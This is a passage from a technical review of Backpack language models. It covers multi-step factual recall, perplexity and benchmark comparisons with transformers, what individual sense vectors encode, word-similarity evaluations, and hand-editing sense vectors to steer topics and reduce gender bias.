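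### A two-step question

A Backpack could complete the prompt "The country where Messi was born is" by adding two sense vectors. Sense 7 of "Messi" has both "Argentina" and "Barcelona" among its five top-scoring tokens. If a sense of "country" raises the scores of country names, the sum of the two puts "Argentina" first. One-step recall of this kind fits the Backpack form well. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) proves that one attention layer without a feed-forward network, which is itself a Backpack, can do it perfectly with embeddings whose dimension grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects.

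The prompt "The capital of the country where Messi was born is" doesn't contain "Argentina", whose vectors would probably make "Buenos Aires" more likely. A transformer can supply the missing country. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studied a similar prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", in Google's 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4B. From an early layer on, the researchers could read "Texas" off the vector at the position of "Dallas". When they replaced the Texas part of that vector with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, and similar swaps worked for 92% of 40 pairs of US cities. For cities outside the US, the capital usually became readable at the end of the prompt no later than the country did. This looks more like a memorised shortcut, although swapping the country still changed the answer.

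A Backpack's weight network is a transformer and could form an "Argentina" vector in the same way, but it outputs only weights, so that vector never enters the sum. "Buenos Aires" can score higher than another capital only if at least one sense vector of a word in the prompt gives it a higher score than that capital.

Training could give "Messi" a sense that raises the score of "Buenos Aires" directly, which in effect stores the answer to the two-step question in advance. But with 10 relations such as birthplace, employer and capital, each name would need up to 100 two-step answers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that transformers that can't write down the intermediate step similarly need either embeddings that contain the answers to all possible chains or a large lookup table in the weights.

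A Backpack could also use a lookup table, provided it could express the result through the weights on ordinary words. In this invented example, two sense indices of "capital" and "country" give scores to four capitals:

| Sense | Buenos Aires | Lima | Madrid | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital", sense A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "country", sense A | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| "capital", sense B | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
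| "country", sense B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If both indices put their weight on "capital", Buenos Aires scores 2 and no other city scores more than 0. Moving only sense B's weight to "country" makes Lima the top city, moving only sense A's makes it Madrid, and moving both makes it Oslo. The weight network can thus pick any of the four without help from the vectors of "Messi". Sixteen indices would allow 65,536 such combinations, more than enough for the world's capitals. So two-step questions aren't impossible for a Backpack, but training would have to produce a code like this, and it's unclear whether it would.

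If the answer is in a sense vector of "Messi", one can find and change it there, but if it is in a code, the fact is inside the weight network and no edit to the name's vectors will remove it. In both cases, changing Messi's country to Portugal in the sense that raises "Argentina" would probably leave "Buenos Aires" as the answer to the two-step question. Ordinary models often fail in this way. In one example from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), a version of Qwen2.5 learned from fine-tuning that gelato comes from Portugal but still named Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

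Writing out the intermediate step should help a Backpack a great deal. Once the model has written "Messi was born in Argentina", the weighted sum can include the 16 sense vectors of "Argentina", and only one step of the question remains. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a similar benefit for transformers, which can look up the embedding of each intermediate answer after writing it. If the argument about the sum is right, a Backpack should gain more than a transformer of the same size.

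Nobody appears to have tested these predictions. Hewitt and colleagues include no two-step questions in their evaluations, and LAMA, the factual test Cruz and Aji used on converted Backpacks, tests one fact at a time. The small size of existing Backpacks also makes the predictions hard to test. Gemma-3-4B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as the main English Backpack, answered only 25 of 46 questions about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. At the Backpack's size, both a Backpack and a transformer would probably miss most real-world questions, so a fair comparison might require training both on a small world of invented facts, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with their transformers.

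## Training Backpacks from scratch: accuracy, size and speed

Most of the evidence that Backpacks can match transformers at predicting English comes from six models that Hewitt and colleagues trained in 2023. At each of three sizes (Micro, Mini and Small), they trained a transformer and a Backpack whose weight network had the same shape as that transformer. The Small Backpack is the main English model discussed in the earlier sections.

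### The 2023 comparison

All six models were trained on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web pages OpenAI used for GPT-2. Training took 100,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, for a total of 52 billion tokens, or roughly five passes through the dataset. Every Backpack had 16 senses per token, and its sense network made it larger than the Transformer it was compared with.

Hewitt and colleagues measured perplexity on OpenWebText pages held back from training and on Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. They also used two tests with right and wrong answers, LAMBADA and BLiMP. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. People can guess this word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone, so the test measures the use of distant context. BLiMP consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The nurses sing" and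 "The nurses sings". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | Wikitext perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro Backpack | 40M | 31.5 | 71.5 | 110 | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| Micro transformer | 30M | 34.4 | 79.5 | 201 | 21.3% | 77.8% |
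| Mini Backpack | 100M | 23.5 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 31.6% | 76.2% |
| Mini transformer | 70M | 24.5 | 52.8 | 58.8 | 29.7% | 80.4% |
| Small Backpack | 170M | 20.1 | 40.9 | 26.5 | 37.5% | 76.3% |
| Small transformer | 124M | 20.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 34.9% | 81.9% |

The Backpacks did better on everything except BLiMP, but their lead in perplexity shrank as the models grew. It went from 8% to 4% to 0.5% on OpenWebText, and from 10% to 7% to 3% on Wikitext. The sense network's extra parameters don't explain the shrinking lead, since they add about a third to the Micro model and slightly more to the Small one. If the trend continued, a larger Backpack would do worse than a transformer the size of its own weight network. Sun and Hewitt found this in Chinese, at the larger of the two sizes they trained.

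Three sizes are too few to extrapolate from, though, and Hewitt and colleagues only had the budget to train each Small model once. They also used default training settings without tuning them. Skianis and colleagues trained ordinary Backpacks from three random starting points each, and the perplexities had a standard deviation of 0.12 at 70 million parameters and 0.13 at 170 million. Judged by that variation, 20.1 and 20.2 are tied, while the leads at the two smaller sizes are much too large to be chance.

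### The grammar test

The Backpacks' BLiMP deficit grows with model size, from 2.2 points at Micro to 4.2 at the middle size and 5.6 at Small. From Micro to Small, the transformers improved by 4.1 points and the Backpacks by only 0.7. The largest Backpack scored below the smallest transformer, which has less than a fifth as many parameters. Hewitt and colleagues call the mixed results curious and don't explain them.

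One possibility is that BLiMP sentences are short. The bound derived in the previous section limits a Backpack to at most 112 dimensions when a text has eight different tokens with 16 senses each. That is 29% of the 384 dimensions in the Micro model but only 15% of the 768 in the Small one, so short texts restrict wider models proportionally more. The Backpacks do well on LAMBADA, whose passages are much longer. But a small reachable set can still contain good predictions, so the bound doesn't prove that length is the cause.

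Grammar may also be harder to express through weights on fixed vectors. In Chen and Kim's experiments, for example, the choice between a singular and a plural verb depended heavily on the weight of a sense of "the". Skianis and colleagues found a similar small weakness when they trained simple classifiers to identify a word's part of speech from a model's final representation. At 350 million parameters, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time for a Backpack and 86.9% for a transformer. One could try to separate the two explanations by putting the same unrelated paragraph in front of every BLiMP sentence. If length is the problem, the Backpack should catch up with the transformer.

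### Backpacks and transformers of equal size

Comparing a 170-million-parameter Backpack with a 124-million-parameter transformer is a reasonable way to measure what a given transformer loses by having to predict through a weighted sum. It is less useful to someone with a fixed amount of memory, who would want a comparison with a transformer of the same total size as the Backpack.

A straight line between the transformers' 2023 scores, with parameters and perplexity both on logarithmic scales, gives rough perplexity estimates of about 30.7 for a 40-million-parameter transformer and 21.7 for a 100-million-parameter one. The Backpacks of those sizes had perplexities of 31.5 and 23.5, about 3% and 8% worse.

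Skianis and colleagues made the comparison directly in 2026 and found larger gaps:

| Training text | Size | Backpack perplexity | Transformer perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 70M | 24.60 | 21.09 |
| OpenWebText | 350M | 20.48 | 18.02 |

The Backpack is 17% worse at the smaller size and 14% worse at the larger. The two rows use different texts, so they don't show whether the gap shrinks as the models get larger.

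At 70 million parameters, the transformer had 14 blocks and the Backpack's weight network had 8, because the sense network used up the rest of the parameters. Skianis and colleagues also trained a transformer with only 8 blocks, which had 51 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 23.38. The six missing blocks therefore account for 2.29 of the 3.51 perplexity points between the Backpack and the full-size transformer.

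The other 1.22 points are more surprising, because the Backpack did worse than a transformer with as many blocks as its own weight network. In 2023 the Mini Backpack, also with 8 blocks, did better than such a transformer. Shorter training may be the reason. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that Backpacks take longer to converge than transformers, but didn't say how much longer. Going by the published settings, the 2026 models were trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, a fortieth of the 2023 amount. Longer training clearly helps a Backpack a lot. When Skianis and colleagues tested the released 170-million-parameter model from 2023, its perplexity on OpenWebText was 19.6. Their own Backpack had twice the parameters but a quarter of the training tokens, and its perplexity was 20.48.

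The 2023 tie hasn't had a proper independent replication. Skianis and colleagues trained a 170-million-parameter Backpack on OpenWebText. It reached 23.84 after 13 billion tokens, but they had no transformer of that size to compare it with.

Their experiments also suggest how much accuracy the Backpack loses through its main guarantee, that every sense's direction stays constant. The variant with negative weights, which gives up that guarantee, reached 23.52 at 70 million parameters, 1.08 better than the ordinary Backpack and nearly level with the 8-block transformer. The variant also has a second set of queries and keys, so not all of the gain comes from allowing negative weights. A control model that added the two softmaxes instead of subtracting them gained 0.30. Keeping every sense's direction constant therefore seems to worsen the result by about 0.8 points at this size. At 350 million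 parameters, the variant's whole advantage fell to 0.52.

Keeping the last step linear reduces performance by about as much. When Skianis and colleagues inserted a small non-linear network before the logits, the ordinary Backpack improved by 0.63, but the sense vectors' contributions were no longer exact.

### How many senses a Backpack needs

Hewitt and colleagues trained four more Mini-sized Backpacks with different numbers of senses. To save computing time, they stopped at 50,000 steps and used a narrower sense network. The weight network and embeddings had 72.7 million parameters in all four. Skianis and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on WikiText-103, training for 8,000 steps. The perplexities from this experiment aren't comparable with the 2023 ones, but the changes from row to row are.

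| Senses per token | Parameters (2023) | Perplexity (2023) | Perplexity (Skianis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3M | 38.5 | not tested |
| 4 | 75.6M | 29.3 | 34.6 |
| 16 | 80.5M | 26.0 | 30.4 |
| 64 | 100.2M | 24.0 | 28.0 |

Going from one sense to four cut perplexity by 24% while adding less than 2% to the parameters, so model size can't be the main reason for the improvement. A Backpack with one sense is close to word2vec with weights from a transformer, and evidently good weights alone aren't enough. The one-sense Backpack has a perplexity of 38.5, which is worse than the Micro transformer's, even though the Micro transformer has well under half the parameters. However, the Micro transformer trained for twice as long.

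The next two steps brought improvements of 11% and 8% in 2023, and 12% and 8% in the later experiment. The results are close even though the two groups used different texts and training lengths. Neither experiment can separate the effect of the extra vectors from that of the extra weights, because every sense index has its own set of weights over the text.

Results were still improving at 64 senses, but each added sense makes the model larger. With 64 senses, the last matrix of the Small model's sense network would have 151 million parameters, more than the entire weight network. Someone looking for the source of a bias would also have to check 64 vectors per word instead of 16.

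### Speed and memory

A Backpack takes about 1.4 times as long to process a text as a transformer the size of its weight network. Hewitt and colleagues measured this on an A100 GPU with batches of 32 texts of 512 tokens each, and the ratio was nearly the same at all three model sizes. Much of the extra time comes from the Backpack's extra parameters. When Skianis and colleagues compared Backpacks with transformers that had the same number of parameters, the Backpack trained only 7% slower at 70 million parameters and 4% slower at 350 million.

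After training, a lookup table can replace the sense network. For the Small model, the table would take 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, against about 0.34 gigabytes for the model's parameters. Most of the table can stay in ordinary memory because, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, the chip needs only the vectors of the tokens in the current text. For 512 tokens, that is at most 8,192 vectors, or about 13 megabytes.

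A table doesn't help during training, because the sense vectors change at every step. It also doesn't remove the final weighted sum, which takes more computation than a normal attention step. For each of the 16 senses, the model adds up vectors of 768 numbers, whereas an attention head in the smallest GPT-2 adds up vectors of 64. Hewitt and colleagues give no timings for a Backpack that uses a table, so it's unclear how much of the factor of 1.4 would remain.

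### The largest Backpacks

Hewitt and colleagues were unable to go beyond 170 million parameters in their experiments, and they name scaling as a fundamental uncertainty. Within days of their paper, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released *levanter-backpack-1b* (2023), which has 1.4 billion parameters and seems to be the largest Backpack released. According to Stanford CRFM's *Model Card for Levanter-Backpack-1.4B*, training on OpenWebText took 450,000 steps and about 8.6 days on 128 Google TPU cores.

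The configuration file on Hugging Face lists 36 blocks, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 48 senses per token. The weight network therefore has the same shape as GPT-2 Large, which has roughly 770 million parameters. If the sense network is laid out as in the smaller models, its last matrix alone has about 550 million parameters. The model is correctly described as a billion-parameter Backpack, but its weight network, which processes the context, is only about six times the size of the Small model's.

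The model card includes a training loss curve but no test scores, so this model provides little evidence about whether Backpacks perform as well as Transformers at larger sizes. A comparison should be possible without training a new model. Stanford CRFM's *Levanter 1.0 Release Announcement* lists a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, also trained on OpenWebText, among the models released alongside the Backpack. The two may have been trained on different amounts of text, but even a rough comparison would be informative, and nobody appears to have published one.

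The next largest Backpacks come from work on other languages. In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) trained English Backpacks with weight networks of 345 and 762 million parameters. With the 16 senses they describe, the full models should have about 425 and 890 million parameters. They used a rule for dividing a computing budget between parameters and data to set the amount of training text for each model size. After adaptation to Indonesian and Swahili, larger models did better, so the architecture benefits from scale. But they don't report English scores or compare the Backpacks with transformers of the same size, so it's unclear whether a transformer would have benefited more.

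Anyone who wants a larger Backpack currently has to train it from scratch. Cruz and Aji tried to convert an existing transformer instead, and its predictions became much worse. This may be one reason later projects often reuse the 170-million-parameter model from 2023.

One of those projects suggests that the small model is also competitive after further training on a specific task. In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 530,000 example queries to rank passages by how well they answer a search query. They scored each ranking as one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or zero if there was none in the top ten. The Backpack averaged 0.334, and a GPT-2 model that they describe as size-matched averaged 0.316. Their ranker passes the weighted sum of sense vectors through a small non-linear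 network to produce a score, so it isn't strictly a Backpack any more. The result is therefore better evidence that the sum carries useful information than that a linear readout of it is enough.

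## What individual sense vectors encode

One reads a sense vector by computing its vocabulary projection and sorting the 50,257 tokens by score. The sense makes the top tokens more likely relative to the rest and the bottom tokens less likely. For example, the top tokens for sense 12 of "tasty" in the 170-million-parameter English model include "tasty", "culinary", "tasted", "delicious" and "taste". Deciding what the listed words have in common takes judgement, although the scores themselves are exact.

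### Roles that recur across words

Hewitt and colleagues looked through such lists and found that the same sense index often has a similar role across many words. The role labels in this table are theirs, slightly shortened.

| Sense index | Role | Word | Five highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | related words | quickly | quick, quickest, quick, quicker, fast |
| 12 | related words | believe | belief, Belief, beliefs, believing, believe |
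| 3 | next word piece | pizza | cutter, tracker, iol, makers, maker |
| 3 | next word piece | interest | rate, rates, groups, waivers, waiver |
| 14 | objects of verbs | build | bridges, wall, lasting, ig, rapport |
| 14 | objects of verbs | appreciate | finer, nuance, beauty, irony, simplicity |
| 7 | associations of proper nouns | Apple | macOS, iCloud, Siri, iOS, tv |
| 7 | associations of proper nouns | Obama | Dreams, Barack, Ob, Michelle, Jeremiah |

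"Quick" appears twice because the tokenizer has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. Some of the odd entries have plausible explanations. "Iol" probably continues "pizza" into "pizzaiolo", a pizza maker, and "Dreams" is the first word of Obama's memoir *Dreams from My Father*. Others, such as "ig" for "build", have no obvious explanation.

Sense 3 stores which tokens tend to come directly after a word. For "the", its top tokens are "slightest", "same", "entirety", "rest" and "latter". Sense 14 covers looser grammatical relationships. For verbs such as "build" and "appreciate", it stores their objects, and for nouns it stores words that modify them, such as "maintaining", "wellbeing" and "teamwork" for "importance".

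The senses of one word can behave very differently. For "science", sense 3 raises the scores of "fiction", "literacy" and "denial", which often follow the word. Sense 8 raises "clones", "experiments" and "rats", sense 9 raises "religion", and sense 7 raises "replication", "citation" and "Hubble". Sense 10 raises "settled" and several pieces of that word, as in the phrase "the science is settled".

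That last example also shows that an index can have several roles. For many profession nouns, sense 10 encodes gender, which is unrelated to "settled". Hewitt and colleagues write that sense 12 encodes relatedness for almost all words. However, they don't count how many words fit each label, and they chose the examples themselves.

### All 16 senses of "quickly"

"Quickly" is the only word for which Hewitt and colleagues print every sense, with the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring tokens of each. The complete set is much messier than the selected examples. Here are the first four tokens of six of the senses:

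| Sense of "quickly" | Highest-scoring tokens | Lowest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | quick, quickest, quick, quicker | kins, Host, loudspe, enced |
| 9 | slowly, Slowly, Slow, conveniently | WM, isf, fb, WF |
| 13 | oted, distances, outed, aught | quick, quick, quickly, Quick |
| 4 | stro, zn, strokes, uling | Poké, slow, slower, slows |
| 10 | tering, Bers, Fed, ascus | prototype, projector, reconcil, prominently |
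| 15 | Sims, Noir, TMZ, Streets | thal, imble, iquid, initialized |

Usually only one of a sense's two lists is coherent. The top tokens of sense 13, for example, look like noise, but the sense clearly lowers words for speed. On a generous reading, about two thirds of the 16 senses have at least one list with a recognisable theme. Senses 1, 7, 10, 14 and 15 don't seem to have any. Hewitt and colleagues think some of the unreadable senses mainly serve other parts of speech. This would fit sense 7, whose role concerns proper nouns. For "quickly", it raises "asuring", "delusion" and "stimulated".

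Some senses of "quickly" also have opposing effects, with senses 2 and 12 making "quick" and related words more likely and senses 5 and 13 making them less likely. The net effect on "quick" in a given sentence depends on how the model weights the senses there, so it can't be determined from any single sense's word list. This could be useful, since a text about speed will contain related words but rarely the same one twice in a row.

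### What a top-ten list leaves out

A list of a sense vector's ten highest-scoring tokens covers 0.02% of the vocabulary. Even a vector of random numbers has such a list, so the list alone doesn't show that a vector encodes anything. It also omits how far those tokens score above the rest. If the 50,257 scores followed a bell curve, the top ten would lie roughly 3.5 to 4 standard deviations above the average by chance.

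In a student report for a Stanford course, Chen and Kim plotted all the scores of a sense instead of listing the extremes. For content words such as "sports" and "man", the scores formed bell curves. For function words such as "and" and "the", several senses had lopsided distributions or more than one peak. Chen and Kim then marked 50 words of one grammatical class, such as plural nouns, on each plot. For some senses of function words, the marked words clustered around one of the peaks or in the longer tail. Senses like these seem to shift a whole class of words at once, which is hard to see from ten examples.

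The clearest cases came from the lowest-scoring words. Sense 5 of "the" assigns low scores to plural verbs, and sense 9 of "and" to past-tense verbs such as "consulted", "drew" and "nodded".

Chen and Kim tested the first of these readings by multiplying sense 5 of "the" by factors between −0.5 and 2, using the same kind of sentence as in their weight swaps. Strengthening the sense pushed the model towards singular verbs and weakening it pushed the model towards plural ones, as the list suggests. The effect was weaker in longer sentences. Such a test supports a label better than plausibility alone, but most of the labels haven't been tested this way.

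### Agreement with human similarity ratings

Interpreting lists of words is subjective, so Hewitt and colleagues also compared the sense vectors with human ratings of word pairs from four datasets. The ratings in SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, which contains only verbs, measure similarity in a strict sense, while those in RG-65 and WordSim-353 measure relatedness more broadly. "Coffee" and "cup", for example, are closely related but not similar.

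For each pair, the model's similarity score is the cosine of the two words' vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1. The scores don't have to match the human ratings, only to put the pairs in the same order. Spearman correlation, written ρ, measures how well the two orders agree. In this invented example, rank 1 is the most similar pair:

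| Word pair | Human rank | Model's cosine | Model's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick, fast | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| car, bicycle | 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| coffee, cup | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| noon, string | 4 | 0.0 | 4 | 0 |

With n pairs and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Here that gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

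A Backpack has 16 vectors per word, so there are several ways to compare two words. The simplest is to pick one sense index ℓ and take the cosine of the two vectors at that index:

similarity(x, y; ℓ) = cos(C(x,ℓ), C(y,ℓ))

Hewitt and colleagues also tried measuring similarity by the minimum of the 16 cosines, so that two words count as similar only if they are similar in every sense. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the researchers average the pieces' vectors.

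| Vectors | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.523 | 0.418 | 0.670 | 0.706 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Small transformer, 124 million parameters | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
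| Backpack, minimum over senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Best specialised method, one vector per word | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
| Best specialised method, several vectors per word | 0.605 | 0.528 | not given | 0.807 |

Sense 12 beats GPT-J on three of the four collections, although GPT-J has 35 times as many parameters. It scores slightly lower on RG-65, but that collection has only 65 pairs, so the difference means little. The comparison is a bit unfair to the large models because it uses only their embedding tables, not what their later layers compute. The specialised methods of the time, which extracted word vectors from full models, mostly score higher than the Backpack.

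The Small transformer is a better comparison because Hewitt and colleagues trained it on the same text as the Backpack. Sense 12 scores 0.04 to 0.12 higher than the transformer's embeddings on all four collections. Skianis and colleagues found a similar gap within their 70-million-parameter Backpack, where the best sense reached 0.70 on WordSim-353 and the model's own token embeddings reached only about 0.45. Those embeddings are the sense network's only input, so they must already contain the information, in a form that cosine similarity between them doesn't capture.

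The results also fit the roles from the word lists. Sense 14, which deals with the objects of verbs, does best on verbs. Two verbs that take the same objects, such as "build" and "construct", tend to mean similar things. The minimum does best on SimLex-999 and much worse than sense 12 on the two relatedness collections. This makes sense because "coffee" and "cup" have a lot in common in some respects and little in others, and the minimum reflects the respect in which they differ most.

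### How much the choice of sense matters

The best Backpack measure differs from one collection to the next, and Hewitt and colleagues give no rule for choosing it. There are 17 measures to try, one for each of the 16 senses plus the minimum. Anyone who tries them all on the test data and picks the best for each collection will report scores that are somewhat too high.

The main finding doesn't depend on this choice. It holds without the other two Backpack rows, because sense 12 beats word2vec and the Small transformer on every collection. Hewitt and colleagues may still have picked sense 12 because of its scores. Choosing a sense on half of the word pairs and scoring it on the other half would remove that doubt.

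Skianis and colleagues retested the released model and also found that the minimum did best on SimLex-999 and a single sense did best on RG-65 and WordSim-353. Their scores were 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the original ones, which they attributed partly to picking the best sense for each collection and partly to differences in word coverage. Picking a sense per collection therefore seems to add a few hundredths at most.

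Results from Backpack models suggest that only some senses encode word similarity. In a model with 16 senses, six had a correlation above 0.6 with the ratings in WordSim-353. With 64 senses, only eight did. The additional senses improved the model's predictions, so they presumably encode something useful that similarity ratings don't measure.

Skianis and colleagues also used the equivalence between attention and Backpacks to extract sense-like vectors from the attention heads of an ordinary transformer. The best of the transformer's 112 heads scored 0.475 on WordSim-353, compared with 0.731 for the best sense in their Backpack variant with negative weights. So these tests measure something that a Backpack learns in training and that one can't simply extract from a transformer's attention heads.

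### Why the senses specialise

A Backpack's senses take on different roles, even though its training doesn't explicitly require them to. Hewitt and colleagues suggest three reasons for this, each explaining a different part of the pattern.

One reason a word's senses differ from each other is that redundant senses are wasteful. If one sense of every word were a linear combination of the others, the model would in effect have fewer senses, and the experiments with 1 to 64 senses showed that this makes predictions worse. This argument doesn't explain why the senses are meaningful, because sixteen random vectors of 768 numbers would also be linearly independent.

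The shared sense network is another possible reason why roles recur across the vocabulary, because it gives words with similar embeddings similar vectors at each index. It doesn't explain why index 12 encodes relatedness and index 3 encodes next tokens, which may well be an accident of training. Chen and Kim found that in a Backpack with 64 senses, sense 44 had the gender role that sense 10 has in the main model.

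No direct evidence supports this explanation, because every model discussed so far uses a shared network. A small Backpack with a separately trained vector for every sense would test it. If its senses no longer had matching roles across words, the shared network would be the likely cause of the matching roles in the existing models.

The remaining explanation involves the weights. Each index has its own queries and keys, so the weight network can learn a characteristic pattern for it. Training pulls a sense vector towards the embeddings of the tokens that actually came next, in proportion to the sense's weight at that point. Suppose the weight network usually puts most of the weight for index 3 on the latest token. Sense 3 of "pizza" then has a large weight mainly when "pizza" is the latest token, so training pulls it towards tokens that directly follow "pizza", such as "cutter" and "maker".

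Chen and Kim observed that the weight network often activates sense 3 of the token just before the prediction. But this doesn't show whether the weighting pattern or the sense's role came first, since a sense that stores next tokens is also most useful in that position. They propose freezing a trained model's sense vectors and training a new weight network for them, or freezing the weight network and training new sense vectors. If the new vectors developed the same roles as the old ones, this would be strong evidence that the weights determine the roles.

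### Sense vectors and dictionary senses

Hewitt and colleagues say that sense vectors, despite their name, encode "predictive utility" rather than the separate meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bank". "Quickly" has 16 sense vectors although it has basically one meaning, and "the" also has 16. A single sense vector can also mix an ambiguous word's meanings. In a Backpack trained by Skianis and colleagues, the two senses most specific to "rock" both combined music and geology. One had "punk", "metal" and "shale" among its top tokens, and the other had "bedrock", "punk" and "Stones".

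In the variant with negative weights, one sense vector for "rock" had "canyon" among its top words, and another had "garage", "punk" and "gig". This is a single example, and the variant did no better than the other models on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. All the models scored between 53% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The vectors inside the weight network did no better, so models of this size are probably too weak for the test to be informative.

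A Backpack can still respond to a word's meaning through the weights on its sense vectors. Skianis and colleagues took one sense of "bank" related to finance and another related to rivers, and measured the weight each received at the word itself. In an ordinary Backpack, the finance sense had a weight of 0.09 in a sentence about a river and 0.36 in one about money. The river sense had nearly the same weight in both, 0.07 in the first and 0.06 in the second. The weights seem to reflect the financial meaning, but the model doesn't switch from one vector to the other when the meaning changes.

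Predictions normally need many sense vectors at once. Cruz and colleagues tested this by keeping only the most heavily weighted sense of each token in English Backpacks that they had adapted to four other languages. In Swahili, the average loss per token rose from 2.98 to 8.77, raising perplexity from about 20 to over 6,000. A large drop in quality was likely because the models had never trained with one sense at a time. But if a token's senses were alternative meanings, and a sentence needed only one of them, removing the rest should have done much less damage.

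### Finding the senses behind a prediction

A word list shows what a sense would do if it had a large weight. Chen and Kim rank the senses that matter for a particular prediction by multiplying each sense's weight by its score for the predicted token. The token just before the prediction tends to dominate this ranking, because its sense 3 raises the scores of tokens that usually follow it. They therefore prefer to compare the predicted token with an alternative, as they did with "she" and "he" in the nurse example, which cancels any contribution that supports both tokens equally.

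They also used this contrast to look for patterns across 500 Wikipedia sentences for the word "black", comparing "black" with each of the 1,000 most common tokens. They then grouped the alternatives that the model distinguished from "black" using similar evidence. "White" was grouped with "American", "British" and "European" at sense index 0, and with "short", "right" and "Red" at index 1. The groups look like descriptions of people and of colours, which is closer to dictionary meanings than the sense vectors are. However, they also include unrelated words, such as "been" and "director" in the first group.

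Ranking senses by contribution is a good guide to how much removing them from the sum affects a prediction. In the deletion experiment described earlier, Skianis and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten largest contributions. In an ordinary Backpack, this cut the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 4, while keeping ten random contributions cut it by a factor of well over 1,000. A person can therefore get a fair idea of a typical prediction from the ten largest terms, although the rest of the sum still matters.

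Other rankings leave out part of this calculation. Afzali and colleagues use only the vectors, ranking each sense index by how far apart its vectors are for pairs such as "he" and "she". This identifies indices that could carry gender, but not whether the model uses them in a given sentence. In their 2024 work on model editing, Hewitt and colleagues rank senses by how much more weight they get in an example than in ordinary text. This finds the senses that are active in that example, including ones that currently contribute nothing to the right answer. The ranking suits their purpose of choosing vectors to change, but it would be a poor explanation of why the model made its prediction.

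## Editing sense vectors by hand: topics, gender bias and facts

Someone who knows which senses contribute to a prediction can change those senses and check whether the prediction changes as expected. Hewitt and colleagues tried this on their 170-million-parameter English model. Without retraining it, they steered it towards chosen topics, weakened its tendency to infer people's gender from their jobs, and made it treat the MacBook as an HP product. The amount of evidence ranges from 8,500 generated texts per setting for topics to three printed samples for facts.

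### Steering text towards a topic

The topic method starts from a few words that name the topic, such as "fashion" and "style". A sense that gives these words high scores probably also gives high scores to related words. Increasing the weight of all such senses should therefore move the text towards the topic without forcing in the topic words.

The method gives each of the model's 804,112 sense vectors a topic score:

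topic score = (sum of the sense's scores for the topic words) / (the sense's highest score for any token)

The division prevents senses with large scores across the board from dominating the ranking. The method then sorts the senses by topic score, splits them into four groups and multiplies each sense's contribution to the prediction by its group's factor, δ. Hewitt and colleagues used three strengths:

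| Group of senses | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Next 15% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Next 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Remaining 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This method is imprecise. At strength 3, it at least triples the contribution of 40% of all senses, or about 320,000 vectors, most of which can't have much to do with fashion.

A text that is already about fashion needs less of a push, so the factors decay towards 1 as the topic appears. For each sense of the token at position j, the method adds up the positive scores that the sense gives to the tokens written so far. If that total is a, the current factor is

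b = σ(6 − f·a) × (1 + j)/100

current factor = b·δ + (1 − b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and f is 7.5 divided by the largest δ in use. For example, a sense of the 50th token with δ = 2.2 gets a factor of 1.60 if the text so far contains nothing that the sense favours, and 1.01 once the scores add up to 3. The term (1 + j)/100 gives more weight to recent tokens. Taken literally, it also means that the method has very little effect at the start of a text, since at strength 2 the first ten tokens get factors of at most 1.12.

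The published version of the second formula has 1 − a where the version above has 1 − b. This must be a mistake, because a can be much larger than 1, which would make 1 − a negative. The paper's text also describes the result as a mixture of δ and 1, weighted by b.

For the test, Hewitt and colleagues took 17 topics from an existing classifier for tweets and used their names as topic words. They generated 500 texts per topic at each strength and counted a text as a success if the classifier gave the intended topic a probability above 50%. They measured text quality with MAUVE, a score that approaches 1 as a collection of generated texts becomes statistically similar to a collection of human ones.

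The competing method was PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), a 2019 technique for ordinary transformers, which Hewitt and colleagues applied to their Small transformer. At each token, PPLM uses gradients to shift the transformer's internal vectors so that topic words become more likely. A larger shift gives stronger control over the topic.

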